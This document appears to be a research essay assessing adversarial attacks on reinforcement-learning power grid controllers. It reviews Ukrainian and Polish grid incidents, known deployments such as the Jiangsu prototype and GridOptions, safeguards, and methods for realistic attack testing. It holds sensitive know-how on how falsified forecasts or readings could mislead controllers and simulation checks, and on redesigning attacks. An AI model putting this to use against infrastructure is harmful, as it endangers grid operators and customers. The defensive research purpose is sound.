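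Proska and colleagues did not recover the commands sent in 2022, so the opening of the breakers is inferred from the outage and the software involved. The attackers may have had access to the control system for up to three months.

CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to the 30 Polish solar and wind farms to risk disrupting their generation. But losing all 30 would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. An attack study that assumes control of 30 such farms should therefore show why their combined effect would be large enough to matter.

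In these cases, the reported damage came from attackers sending commands, stopping controllers or disabling equipment. Neither Proska and colleagues nor CERT Polska describes an attempt to mislead a learned controller with false readings. The attackers may simply not have come across one, so these cases are not evidence that such a controller would have resisted false readings.

### Why not just open the breakers?

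The control centre is the most convenient place to falsify many readings at once, but it also sends commands to the breakers. An intruder there who wants to cause an outage could try to open them directly. Falsifying the policy's inputs would take more preparation and be less reliable, because the false data might not change the policy's action or might lead to a harmless one.

Past attacks on Ukraine's grid support this argument. In 2015 the attackers opened breakers, and in 2022 they probably did so through the operator's own control software. Proska and colleagues also found that the more recent attacks in Ukraine had fewer separate components than those of 2015 and 2016, which they think probably reflects the faster pace of wartime operations. Attackers in that position seem unlikely to add a complicated calculation if a simple command would work.

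Tjhay and colleagues focus on false inputs partly because the systems that operate grid equipment are well secured and attackers know little about the network's layout. But a congestion controller's readings come largely from those same systems, so the argument is stronger for data that reach the controller another way.

The home battery controller in Broda-Milian and colleagues' study, for example, uses predictions of the weather and electricity prices up to 24 hours ahead. If a utility bought similar forecasts for its controller from an outside company, an intruder at that company could influence the controller by falsifying them, without access to any breaker. A state estimator would not catch the false forecasts, because it checks readings of the grid's present condition. But the same forecasts could also mislead a conventional controller or a human planner, and their effect would shrink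 as newer data arrived.

Access to a wind or solar farm falls in between. An intruder may be able to falsify the farm's reports and interrupt its generation, but have no control over the rest of the grid. According to CERT Polska, Polish distribution operators typically require a restricted type of connection to these sites, which makes it harder to get from a farm into the operator's network. If the operator used a learned voltage controller, false data from the farm could affect equipment that the intruder could not reach directly. But this kind of separation isn't always reliable, because the attackers reached the smaller Polish heat and power plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that connects such sites to the distribution operator.

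Customer devices are often less secure than a utility's equipment. Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that changing a home controller's inputs takes less access than compromising the controller itself. However, someone who had taken over a battery or solar inverter could switch it on or off directly, as attackers do with appliances in Soltan and colleagues' simulations. False data would give the attacker more influence if a controller used one customer's readings to operate other customers' devices. This could happen in a system like MAPDN, where each inverter's policy receives measurements from its whole region.

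An attacker might also prefer false data because it helps them stay hidden. Operators will notice a substation losing power, but a controller that keeps voltages slightly too high for months may just seem badly designed. This would suit someone who wanted to raise costs or wear out equipment, but would be less useful to someone who wanted an outage at a particular time. The Ukrainian outage of 2022 coincided with missile strikes, though Proska and colleagues lack the evidence to say whether the two were linked.

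Direct attacks can also go unrecognised for a while, so an attacker doesn't always need subtle false data to hide the cause. The smaller Polish plant was undergoing maintenance when its turbine stopped, and its staff first blamed the contractor's engineers. CERT Polska investigated the stoppage as a possible cyberattack because it knew about similar events elsewhere.

The direct-control argument is a serious objection to experiments in which the attacker has to falsify readings from all over a transmission grid to cause a blackout. It is much weaker when the attacker has to falsify only a few outside data sources, or when the harm is gradual.

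### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In computer security more broadly, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for counterexamples and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

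Apruzzese and colleagues also examined data from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages in July 2022. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 competition to evade such detectors with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. They needed 320 and 608 queries in total, respectively, fewer than the 1,000 per step in the example above.

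Their explanation is that attackers choose the method that takes the fewest resources, including people's time as well as computing. Researchers rarely measure these resources. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave any cost in money.

Other work suggests the same. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reports that real attackers tend to start by finding a way to query the model without limit. An outsider can do this with a spam filter but probably not with a utility's grid controller. It would be easier with a home battery system, because anyone can buy one. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks, without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based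 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their answer. An incident database contains only what someone noticed and reported, and a misled controller might look like one that had made an ordinary mistake. Phishing also differs from sabotage. The groups behind the grid attacks spent weeks or months preparing, so they would presumably have time for some calculations if they had a reason to do them.

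*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to test a system against a worst-case attacker even if no such attacker exists. One is that a deliberate search may find rare failures that random tests miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If even a strong search finds nothing, the system will probably also cope with unforeseen random conditions.

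Such failures matter more the more often a grid controller acts. One that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a one-in-a-billion failure would occur by chance about once in 9,500 years. If a utility ran the same policy on 1,000 feeders, the failure would occur about once a decade. A white-box attack can show that a harmful combination of readings exists, but not how often it would arise without an attacker.

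Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about a defence except easily replaced secrets such as encryption keys. This is a sensible standard for testing Chung and Zhang's hardened policies, because a utility might use one for years, and an employee or supplier could leak it in that time.

The two groups mostly address different questions, but they disagree about tests against weaker attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues consider it a bare minimum for a defence to stop an attacker who doesn't know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues have the better argument for estimating how likely an attack is today, but Carlini and colleagues' stricter standard seems right for deciding whether to trust a defence.

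Carlini and colleagues expect a system that fails under small, capped changes to fail in more realistic attacks too, but this may not hold for power grids. Their argument makes sense if a realistic attacker has more freedom than the capped one. On a transmission grid, false readings may also have to agree with each other, which would rule out many of the changes that an attack on separate inputs would use. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker can directly access a model's inputs.

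### How far AI tools lower the skill needed

The Polish investigation provides some direct evidence about attackers' use of AI. On the same day as the energy attacks, the attackers tried to destroy data at a manufacturing company. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written the code that overwrote files, because that code differed in style from the rest of the program and contained nonsensical comments. It was meant to be faster than overwriting each file completely, but it was much slower.

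This shows that the attackers probably used AI, but not that they depended on it. We can also learn little from it about the tools available in late 2026, which are much more capable and could shorten the work of developing an attack. Proska and colleagues estimate that the part of the 2022 attack aimed at the substations may have taken as little as two months to develop, with no known help from AI.

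Calculating the false inputs was already one of the easier parts of attacking a learned controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues took two of their gradient attacks from an existing software library. The attacker still has to access the data and understand how the grid will respond. AI tools may help with both, but they would also make it easier to take direct control of the breakers. They could therefore increase the risk to the grid without making the learned controller a more attractive target than the breakers.

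## Find the deployed controller that the result is meant to describe

A skilled attacker with realistic access can mislead a learned controller on a real grid only if a utility uses one. Attack studies rarely name a controller in service that resembles the one they tested. Pan and colleagues, for example, observe that competition controllers struggle after line outages, then remark that "in real life such a failure would lead to a blackout". That would be true only if a grid operator let a similar policy switch lines without anyone approving or correcting its actions.

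A controller described as "deployed" may run in a control centre without affecting the grid, or researchers may only have tested it on a utility's data. To match an attack study to a real controller, readers need to know who operates the controller, what it controls, and whether it learned its policy through reinforcement learning. They also need to know how often it acts and within what limits, whether its actions take effect automatically, and whether it is still running.

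### The Jiangsu prototype

The best-documented candidate is a voltage controller in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. It grew out of Grid Mind, a project at GEIRI North America, a research institute in California. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) describes a plan to first build an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself to play Go. Grid Mind would assist grid operators in the medium term and, in the long term, be the core of a robot that runs the power system.

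Their design has a supervisor verify each suggested action before it reaches the grid. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also has human operators check the actions first, and tested the controller only on the 14-bus network. In this project, "autonomous" seems to have meant that the software worked out an action by itself, even if a person still had to approve it.

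The Jiangsu prototype came next. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* that they installed it in the control centre of State Grid Jiangsu in November 2019. It exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the centre's main software for monitoring and running the grid. It covered the high-voltage network around the city of Zhangjiagang, which had 45 substations and about 100 lines. The policy used voltages, phase angles and line flows to choose voltage settings for five power plants with 12 generators in total. It was meant to cut transmission losses by at least 0.5% while keeping voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and line flows within their limits.

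Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots of the grid. In 1,019 of them, at least one voltage was outside the band. The policy fixed the problem in 1,014 of these and reduced it in the other five. It gave valid settings for 99.41% of all snapshots and cut losses by 3.64% on average.

Diao and colleagues don't state whether the real generators followed these settings, but their results strongly suggest that they didn't. The loss reduction compares each snapshot before and after the policy's action. If the generators had followed the policy, each new snapshot would already have included the earlier savings. Cutting losses by another 3.64% every five minutes would reduce them by 36% within an hour (1 − 0.9636¹² ≈ 0.36), and they would keep falling. The "after" figures much more likely came from power flow calculations, while the real grid kept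 the settings its operators had chosen.

The number of voltage violations also suggests that the prototype was not acting on its own. About 14% of the snapshots started with a violation, which would be surprising if the policy had been fixing nearly all of them on the real grid. Diao and colleagues also mention a separate pilot project, then under way, to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form" by switching capacitors and reactors in a small zone. They would have little reason to describe this as a further step if the prototype had already been acting on its own.

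So the published results probably come from shadow mode, in which software runs on live data but nobody carries out the actions it recommends. Operators may have followed a few recommendations, but they can't have followed most of them.

The success rate is also hard to interpret. The 0.59% of snapshots without valid settings come to about 43, far more than the five with an unresolved voltage violation, so in most of the failures the voltages were apparently fine before the policy acted. Diao and colleagues don't explain whether the policy would have caused a violation in these cases or only failed to save energy. They also copied the snapshots and shuffled them before dividing them into training and test sets, so the policy may have trained on many of the snapshots in the test set.

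There appears to be no public account of how the closed-loop pilot ended or whether the prototype is still running. State Grid Jiangsu's *AI计算推演赋能配电网透明化与智能化* (2024), a presentation on AI in distribution networks, describes a different programme, begun in 2019, that uses AI and existing meters to calculate the condition of medium-voltage lines the company can't afford to monitor fully. This gives operators a better view of the network but doesn't control it. Because the presentation covers distribution, it isn't evidence that the company abandoned the transmission controller. However, Shi, who had worked on the Jiangsu prototype, and colleagues still described practical deployment as "nascent" in their 2024 study of the New England grid model.

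### TenneT, RTE and AI4REALNET

GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, is the clearest European case of AI in a transmission control room, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It suggests ways to rearrange substations so that lines don't overload. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), it searches for a varied set of plans that balance grid security and simplicity differently. Operators see each plan's advantages and drawbacks, choose one or none, and carry out any chosen plan themselves.

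According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions covered only eight substations in a small part of the Dutch grid and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning. It still showed that simple changes could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey of the field, calls it the first tool of its kind in real control rooms.

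TenneT has also worked on reinforcement learning, so GridOptions is easy to confuse with a learned controller. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a controller on a single scenario for the 14-bus network. The controller then kept the simulated grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios. Viebahn works for TenneT and helped develop GridOptions. But an attack on the 14-bus controller would show little about GridOptions, which has no learned policy whose gradient an attacker could follow. False data could still mislead GridOptions' search, but an attacker would have to design the data differently.

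AI4REALNET comes closer to giving real operators reinforcement learning tools. This EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include TenneT and RTE. *AINETUS*, an early 2026 presentation by Bessa, describes the project's software for power grids. Learned assistants suggest actions on a grid simulated in Grid2Op, and a person can adopt them through a shared interface. The project planned to combine the components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, with further releases in September 2026 and March 2027.

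A virtual machine at RTE is for testing software and could be entirely separate from the systems that run the French grid. If the integration went as planned, it would show only that the components worked together. A trial in which operators used the assistants on live data would be much stronger evidence of a comparable controller.

Operators' names on research papers can also give the false impression that reinforcement learning already controls their grids. Marchesini and colleagues include people from RTE, the British operator National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. They designed their benchmark partly because existing reinforcement learning methods struggle with the conditions of real grids. That gives operators a reason to do research, but it is little evidence that they have handed over control.

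### Other uses of AI on the grid

Most of the AI that utilities report using makes predictions, optimizes plans or advises people. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a report on grid operation from the engineering association CIGRE, gives forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support for operators as examples. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes tools that could give ERCOT staff recommendations at critical moments.

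Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that two US utilities credit AI with savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. These are real uses that false data could harm, but they don't show that either utility runs a learned control policy.

Funding announcements are even weaker evidence of deployment, because a funded tool may never enter service. For example, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

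Language-model assistants belong in a separate category, because an experiment that follows the gradient of a small voltage policy can't show how they would respond to an attack. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, describes assistants that would run on a control centre's own computers, since the laboratory considers cloud services off limits under the North American security rules. Someone might mislead such an assistant with false measurements or with text.

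Some experiments use real data or real equipment without being deployments. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 120,000 snapshots from the East China Grid, but its policy changed the output of generators only in numerical experiments. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2023) connected physical devices to a simulated low-voltage grid. This can expose delays and imperfections that a pure simulation leaves out, but the grid served no customers.

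### What the public record contains

The table lists the systems closest to learned control in a transmission control room. GridOptions is included because it is in service, although it isn't a learned controller.

| | Jiangsu prototype | Jiangsu pilot | GridOptions | AI4REALNET assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State Grid Jiangsu | State Grid Jiangsu | TenneT | Tests planned at RTE |
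| Task | Voltage and losses | Voltage in a small zone | Congestion | Congestion |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Optimization | Includes reinforcement learning |
| Decision interval | 5 minutes | Unknown | Plans up to a day ahead | Usually 5 minutes in Grid2Op |
| Authority | Probably shadow mode | Closed loop intended | Advisory | Advisory |
| Limits on actions | Voltage settings at 5 plants | Capacitors and reactors in the zone | Switching at 8 substations (2025) | Grid2Op's rules |
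| Latest public status | Results up to January 2020 | Under way in 2020 | In use, according to a June 2026 survey | Integration planned for April 2026 |

Only the second column might describe a learned controller that acted on a transmission grid without approval, and its results are not public.

The record for other parts of the grid is harder to assess. Utilities could be running learned voltage control on a few distribution feeders without publishing anything about it. Many batteries, microgrids and wind farms belong to private companies, which have even less reason to describe their controllers. Home batteries and commercial buildings are plausible places for early use, because an error there usually costs money and doesn't threaten the grid. The table has no entries for these systems, but that shouldn't count as evidence that none of them use learned control.

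Comparing the attacked controllers with this record shows how far apart they are.

| Attack study | Nearest known system | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (congestion) | GridOptions | It uses optimization, plans a day ahead and leaves the decision to operators |
| Chen and colleagues (voltage) | Jiangsu prototype | It probably ran in shadow mode, and its inputs were voltages and flows, not demand and renewable generation |
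| Chung and Zhang (feeder voltage) | No public example in service | Their attacker could falsify voltages along the whole feeder |
| Dini and colleagues (frequency) | East China experiments | These were also numerical |

An attack study could get much closer to the Jiangsu prototype than any of these. Diao and colleagues published the type of learning algorithm, the kinds of input and the reward. The policy typically had 300 to 500 inputs and five outputs, one for each plant. A researcher could train a similar policy on a synthetic network of about the same size, with 45 substations. The false data would have to pass through a state estimator, because the prototype used snapshots from the energy management system. The study wouldn't reproduce the real network or weights, but it would at least test a kind of controller that has been installed in a control centre.

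### Limits on actions

A deployed policy would be only one part of a larger system. The simplest safeguard in that system is a limit on what the policy can do. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026), the learned controller outputs a number between −1 and 1. Software converts this number into charging or discharging power and caps it at the battery's physical limits.

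Such a limit works no matter how badly false data distort the policy's output, because it doesn't depend on that output being correct. But it doesn't prevent wrong actions within the permitted range. Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 100 kW. If the policy outputs 150 kW, the limit reduces it to 100 kW. If false data make the policy charge the battery at full power when it should discharge at full power, the error is 200 kW, even though both actions are within the limit.

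For the prototype in Jiangsu, Diao and colleagues give 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. as an example of the permitted voltage settings, although they wanted voltages to stay between 0.97 and 1.07. A misled policy could therefore send all five plants a setting of 1.10 p.u. and still be within its action limits. Narrowing the range to the target band would help, but it might also remove settings that the policy sometimes needs to correct a voltage elsewhere.

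Limiting the rate of change would give operators more time. If each plant could move by at most 0.01 p.u. every five minutes, going from 1.00 to 1.10 would take 50 minutes. Operators would probably notice if at least some of their readings were true. The limit would also slow a correct response to a sudden disturbance, so it is better suited to a controller that saves energy than to one that has to prevent a collapse.

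### Simulation checks

Another safeguard simulates each action before carrying it out. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests one in Grid2Op. The policy proposes an action a in state s, and a simulator f predicts the next state. The check accepts the action only if

max ρₗ(f(s, a)) ≤ 1

where ρₗ is the flow on line l as a fraction of its limit, and the maximum is over all lines. Otherwise the software substitutes a safer action.

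On the undisturbed 14-bus network, the check raised average survival from 164 to 188 steps out of 200 and lowered average peak line loading from 92% to 89%. A baseline that applied the same check to random actions survived only 102 steps, so a check that looks one step ahead can't make up for a bad policy. Each action may be acceptable by itself and still leave the grid with fewer safe options later.

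Malik says this kind of safety does not depend on the quality of the policy. That may be fair when the state is accurate, but false data can cause errors in both the policy and this check, as they can in Lehna and colleagues' outage rule. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW and carries 97 MW, but the false data show 85 MW. The policy proposes an action that adds 10 MW. The check predicts 95 MW and accepts the action, and the line ends up carrying 107 MW.

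False data can also make the check block a good action. If the line really carries 85 MW and the false data show 97 MW, the check will reject anything that adds 10 MW, even if the action would relieve a serious overload elsewhere. A grid with the check could therefore do worse than one without it. The check would be more useful against false data if it had its own source of measurements, or if it rejected actions that would be unsafe if the readings were modestly wrong. In the example, a check that kept predicted flows below 80 MW would have prevented the overload, but it would also have left a lot of capacity unused.

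A simulation check is much better at catching the policy's own errors. If the measurements are accurate and the policy chooses an action that would cause an overload, the simulator can predict this and block the action. If an attacker falsifies only the policy's copy of the data, an experiment on a policy without this check probably overstates the harm to a controller that has one. The check may make little difference if the attacker falsifies the data before they reach both the policy and the simulator.

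### When operators approve a bad recommendation

Human approval helps most when the operator has information that the software lacks. An operator might remember that a crew is working on a line, phone a substation to check a strange reading, or recognise that a suggested action makes no sense for the time of day.

But operators may also approve a bad recommendation because it looks right. Grid Mind shows them the recommended action with its expected results. If false data make a high voltage look low, the recommendation to raise it will seem sensible, and the forecast will show the voltage returning to normal. The operator would be checking the policy's response, which is correct for the data it received, when the error is in the data.

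A controller that makes a recommendation every five minutes makes 288 a day, and checking each one for 30 seconds would take 2.4 hours. If 99.41% of recommendations were valid, as in the Jiangsu results, only one or two a day would be invalid. After a few months, many people would start approving them by habit. GridOptions avoids much of this pressure because its operators can consider a plan hours before they need it.

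Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that offering several plans, with evidence for and against each, reduces both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. This seems sensible, because several plans give operators more to think about than a single yes-or-no question. But it wouldn't help much if all the plans came from the same false forecast. If the forecast predicts an overload that doesn't exist, for example, every plan to relieve it is unnecessary.

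They also cite an earlier design in which the software alerts operators when it has little confidence in its next action. These alerts could catch readings unlike anything in the policy's training data. If an attacker made the grid look ordinary, the software's confidence might stay high and operators would get no alert.

An attack study would have to include human operators to estimate how much protection their approval provides. The study would understate the risk if it assumed that operators reject every harmful action and overstate it if it assumed that they approve everything. The right assumption probably depends on the harm, since operators would question a suggestion to disconnect a major line in calm conditions more readily than a small change in a voltage setting.

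### Fallback control

A deployed controller also needs a fallback for when it fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend that even a fully automatic system should be able to return to a lower level of automation and let people intervene in detail. Most grids already have a fallback, because local voltage regulators, governors and human operators did the job before reinforcement learning was applied to it.

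The controller would need a fallback even without attackers. The 7,249 snapshots from Jiangsu cover only about 60% of the five-minute intervals in those six weeks. Diao and colleagues don't explain the gaps, which could come from missing data, calculations without a solution or breaks in the trial. If the controller had been running in closed loop, something else would have had to control the voltage during those gaps.

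The hard part is deciding when to switch. A lost connection is easy to detect, but a policy that makes reasonable decisions on false data shows no obvious fault. AI4REALNET is working on software that predicts when a learned controller will fail. The software might detect situations the policy handles badly, but an attack that makes a dangerous situation look easy could mislead it too.

The fallback may also use the same measurements as the learned policy. If a false voltage reading misleads both the policy and the conventional regulator, switching between them doesn't help. A local regulator with its own voltage sensor would be a much better fallback. If the fallback runs the grid with less margin, an attacker might prefer to trigger the switch, for instance by sending obviously bad data.

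### What a few deployments can and can't show

Benchmark controllers are not a random sample of controllers in service. Researchers attack them because the code is public, the simulator is free and other papers have used them. An operator would choose a controller for other reasons, such as how easily staff can understand it and whether it fits the existing software. The operator might not choose a learned controller, because one without a learned policy did well in the 2026 competition.

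If researchers attacked 50 benchmark policies and 45 failed, the result would show that the weakness is common among policies trained in similar ways, which is a good reason for a utility to test for it. But it would be wrong to conclude that 90% of learned controllers on real grids would fail, because they differ from the benchmark policies in their data, safeguards and authority over the grid.

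Attacks on benchmark policies could overstate or understate how vulnerable fielded controllers are. Fielded controllers would probably have action limits and conventional backups that most benchmark policies lack, but they might also have weaknesses that benchmarks leave out. In Jiangsu, three training processes ran at the same time, and the developers updated them twice a week with recent data. Frequent updates would make an attacker's copy of the policy go out of date, but they could also let the policy learn from false readings. Attacks on a fixed policy can't test either effect.

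The absence of known incidents says little about safety either. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per controller per year, the chance of seeing none in n controller-years is

P(no incidents) = e^(−λn)

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn = 3. A record of n years without incidents therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/n a year. If ten controllers each ran for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be almost one incident per controller every three years.

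The six weeks in Jiangsu amount to 0.115 controller-years, which would rule out only rates above 26 incidents a year. Even that overstates the evidence, because a controller in shadow mode can't disturb the grid however badly it fails. Only time in closed loop, or time in which operators regularly followed the controller's advice, should count towards n. The formula also assumes that somebody recognises and reports every incident, and that attackers are already as interested in the controller as they will be in future.

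Some deployed controllers may be missing from the published record. Utilities have good security reasons not to reveal where an automatic controller is, what inputs it uses or what it is allowed to do. Suppliers may not disclose which learning method a product uses, and internal reports in Chinese or other languages may never reach international journals. Published accounts also tend to cover the start of a project, so surveys can keep listing a prototype as "deployed" long after its operator has switched it off.

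A utility can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking whether it has a learned policy in service, what the policy may do without approval, and whether its safeguards use separate data. An outside researcher usually can't check these things, and should either name the controller that an attack is meant to describe or present the result as a warning about a design that a utility might adopt.

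## Test whether an attack survives a more realistic setting

Researchers who can't find a deployed controller like the one they attacked can still test whether the attack depends on a simplification by adding realistic features one at a time, repeating the attack and measuring what changes. Few studies of learned grid controllers have done this. Most report attacks in a single simulator, and in most of the real-time and hardware tests discussed below, the learned software defends the grid and isn't the target.

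### Five tests

The table lists five tests, roughly from cheapest to most realistic. The costs are rough estimates.

| Test | What it adds | Main cost | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second power flow solver | A check for solver errors and hidden settings | Days of work | Everything between time steps |
| Dynamic simulation with protection | Frequency, fast voltage changes, relays and load shedding | Weeks or months, mostly to find equipment data and relay settings | A real network, communication delays |
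| A utility's network model | Real line limits, spare capacity and substation layouts | A confidentiality agreement and engineers' time | Errors in the utility's records, and anything the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real devices, delays and communication links | Specialised equipment, and simulations that run no faster than real time | Most of the grid, which is still simulated, and its operators |
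| Shadow mode with an altered copy of the data | Live data, with all their gaps and oddities | A utility's cooperation, a security review and months of waiting | The effect of the controller's actions on the grid |

The first test is quick because Grid2Op lets users change the backend and keep the same controller. Two programs that solve the same equations with the same settings should give almost identical voltages. A larger difference usually means that the settings differ. For example, lightsim2grid doesn't enforce limits on generators' reactive power. If only one program fails to find a solution, the simulated blackout may be a numerical failure. If the programs agree, they solved the equations correctly, but the equations may still omit important features of a real grid.

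The dynamic test works best when run twice, first without protection and then with it. In a single run with both, the dynamics might make an attack look worse while protection makes it look milder, which would hide both effects.

A policy trained on a 118-bus network takes inputs specific to that network, so it can't run on the utility's 1,200-bus model. Researchers who switch to the utility's model partway through the sequence have to train a new controller, and then they can't tell whether a different result comes from the network or the controller. If a utility is willing to share its model, it is better to use that model from the start and run the solver and dynamic tests on it too.

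A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices to a real-time simulation of the grid, so simulating one week takes a week and simulating 100 weeks would take nearly two years. Researchers can use faster simulations to find the critical seconds around an attack and run only those on the hardware. Some papers use a real-time simulator with no grid hardware attached, so readers should check which parts were real.

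In the last test, two copies of the controller run on live data. One gets accurate data, and the other gets data that researchers have altered on an isolated computer. Neither copy can send commands, and the altered data must have no way back into the control centre. Researchers can then count how often the two copies choose different actions and use a power flow calculation to estimate the effect of each difference.

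But the grid never responds to the misled copy's actions, so the copy's errors can't build up. If false readings would make it raise the voltage by one step ten times in a row, shadow mode would show ten separate one-step errors rather than their combined effect. Shadow mode can also overstate the harm, because the policy might have corrected its first mistake once the readings changed. A test that lasts a few months may also not include an emergency.

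### Change one feature at a time

To measure the effect of one feature, researchers should run the same policy, scenarios and attack with and without it. They also need runs without the attack in both settings, because the new feature may cause failures by itself. If A₀ and A₁ are the unserved energy without and with the attack in the simpler setting, and B₀ and B₁ are the same quantities in the more realistic one, the effect of the feature on the attack is

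D = (B₁ − B₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

A positive D means the added realism makes the attack more harmful. This comparison has the same form as the one between learned and conventional controllers, except that the setting changes instead of the controller.

An attack that disconnects certain lines at certain times is easy to repeat exactly in a more realistic simulation. If the attack uses false readings, researchers can either replay the recorded changes or have the same attack program calculate new ones from the state of the grid in the new simulation. Replayed changes may stop making sense once the two simulations diverge, while recalculated changes are no longer identical to the originals. Either method is reasonable, but a study should state which it used.

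Keeping the policy the same also puts it at a slight disadvantage, because a utility would adjust a controller before using it in a new setting. Researchers can repeat the experiment with an adjusted controller and report that result separately.

Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to a paired experiment in *Exploring the Effects of Load Altering Attacks on Load Frequency Control*, though with conventional controllers. They simulated sudden rises in demand on the IEEE 39-bus network, using a linear model in Python and a more detailed one on RTDS, a real-time grid simulator. In both models, the network recovered from a 10% rise spread across all areas. After a 20% rise, frequency dipped and recovered in the Python model, but the network became unstable within seconds in the RTDS model.

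The Python model gave generators unlimited reserves, so frequency always returned to nominal, however large the attack. The RTDS model limited the generators' output and valve positions, and the largest sudden rise it could handle was 16%. This supports the earlier concern that linear frequency models underestimate the effects of strong attacks.

However, Forystek and colleagues changed the controller as well as the simulator, which may explain some of the difference. The Python model used a PID controller, while the RTDS model used a simpler integral controller that acted on one generator in each area. The RTDS model also wasn't fully realistic, because it seems to have lacked over-frequency protection. After the 20% rise, frequency swung between 57.9 and 69.3 Hz, although the grid code they cite doesn't require generators to keep operating above 62.5 Hz. Real generators would probably have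 disconnected long before 69 Hz.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers test a learned congestion controller on 100 simulated days, using a quasi-static simulator and a dynamic one that includes protection systems. Both simulators use the same rule for how quickly operators restore power. The table gives average unserved energy per day in megawatt-hours.

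| Setting | No attack | Attack | Increase | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-static, original attack | 4 | 52 | 48 | 28 to 68 |
| Dynamic with protection, original attack | 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 to 30 |
| Dynamic with protection, redesigned attack | 6 | 71 | 65 | 36 to 94 |

The intervals come from

increase ± 1.96 s / √n

where n is the number of days and s is the standard deviation of the daily increases, here 100, 60 and 150 MWh.

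For the original attack, D is 18 − 48 = −30 MWh. If the daily differences have a standard deviation of 90 MWh, the interval for D is −48 to −12 MWh, so the attack is clearly less harmful in the more realistic simulator. Using the same days in both simulators gives a margin of 18 MWh, compared with about 23 MWh for two unrelated sets of days.

The redesigned attack adds 65 MWh in the realistic setting, so D becomes 65 − 48 = 17. With a standard deviation of 160, the interval for D is −14 to 48. The researchers can be confident that the redesigned attack does harm in the realistic setting, but they can't tell whether it does more than the original did in the simple one. Without testing the redesigned attack, they might have concluded that the quasi-static simulator exaggerated the danger by a factor of almost three.

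The real uncertainty would be larger than these intervals suggest, because the formula works poorly with lopsided data. Unserved energy is usually zero but very large on a few days. A single blackout of 1,000 MWh would add 10 MWh to the average over 100 days. It would be better to resample the days many times and see how much the average varies, or to run more days.

The intervals also don't account for errors in the model. Suppose the researchers repeat the last test with some generators set to trip too early, and the increase rises from 65 to 140 MWh. Running more days wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. They would need to find out the real relay settings or report both results.

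### Redesign the attack

As with the attacks through household appliances, researchers should redesign an attack for the new setting before they take its failure as a sign of safety.

An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how much an attack's objective can matter. Their learned controller disconnects some customers after a fault so that the voltage can recover, ideally to 0.95 p.u. within four seconds. On the IEEE 39-bus network, it receives the voltages at four buses and the remaining load at the three buses where it can disconnect customers.

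General-purpose attacks, which push the policy away from its preferred action, reduced the average reward from about −2,300 to between −5,700 and −9,500 but had almost no effect on voltage recovery. The "bad recovery ratio", which reflects how long the voltage stays below the required recovery curve, rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. Attacks designed to make the policy shed no load at all raised the ratio to between 27% and 39%, with the same average change to the readings.

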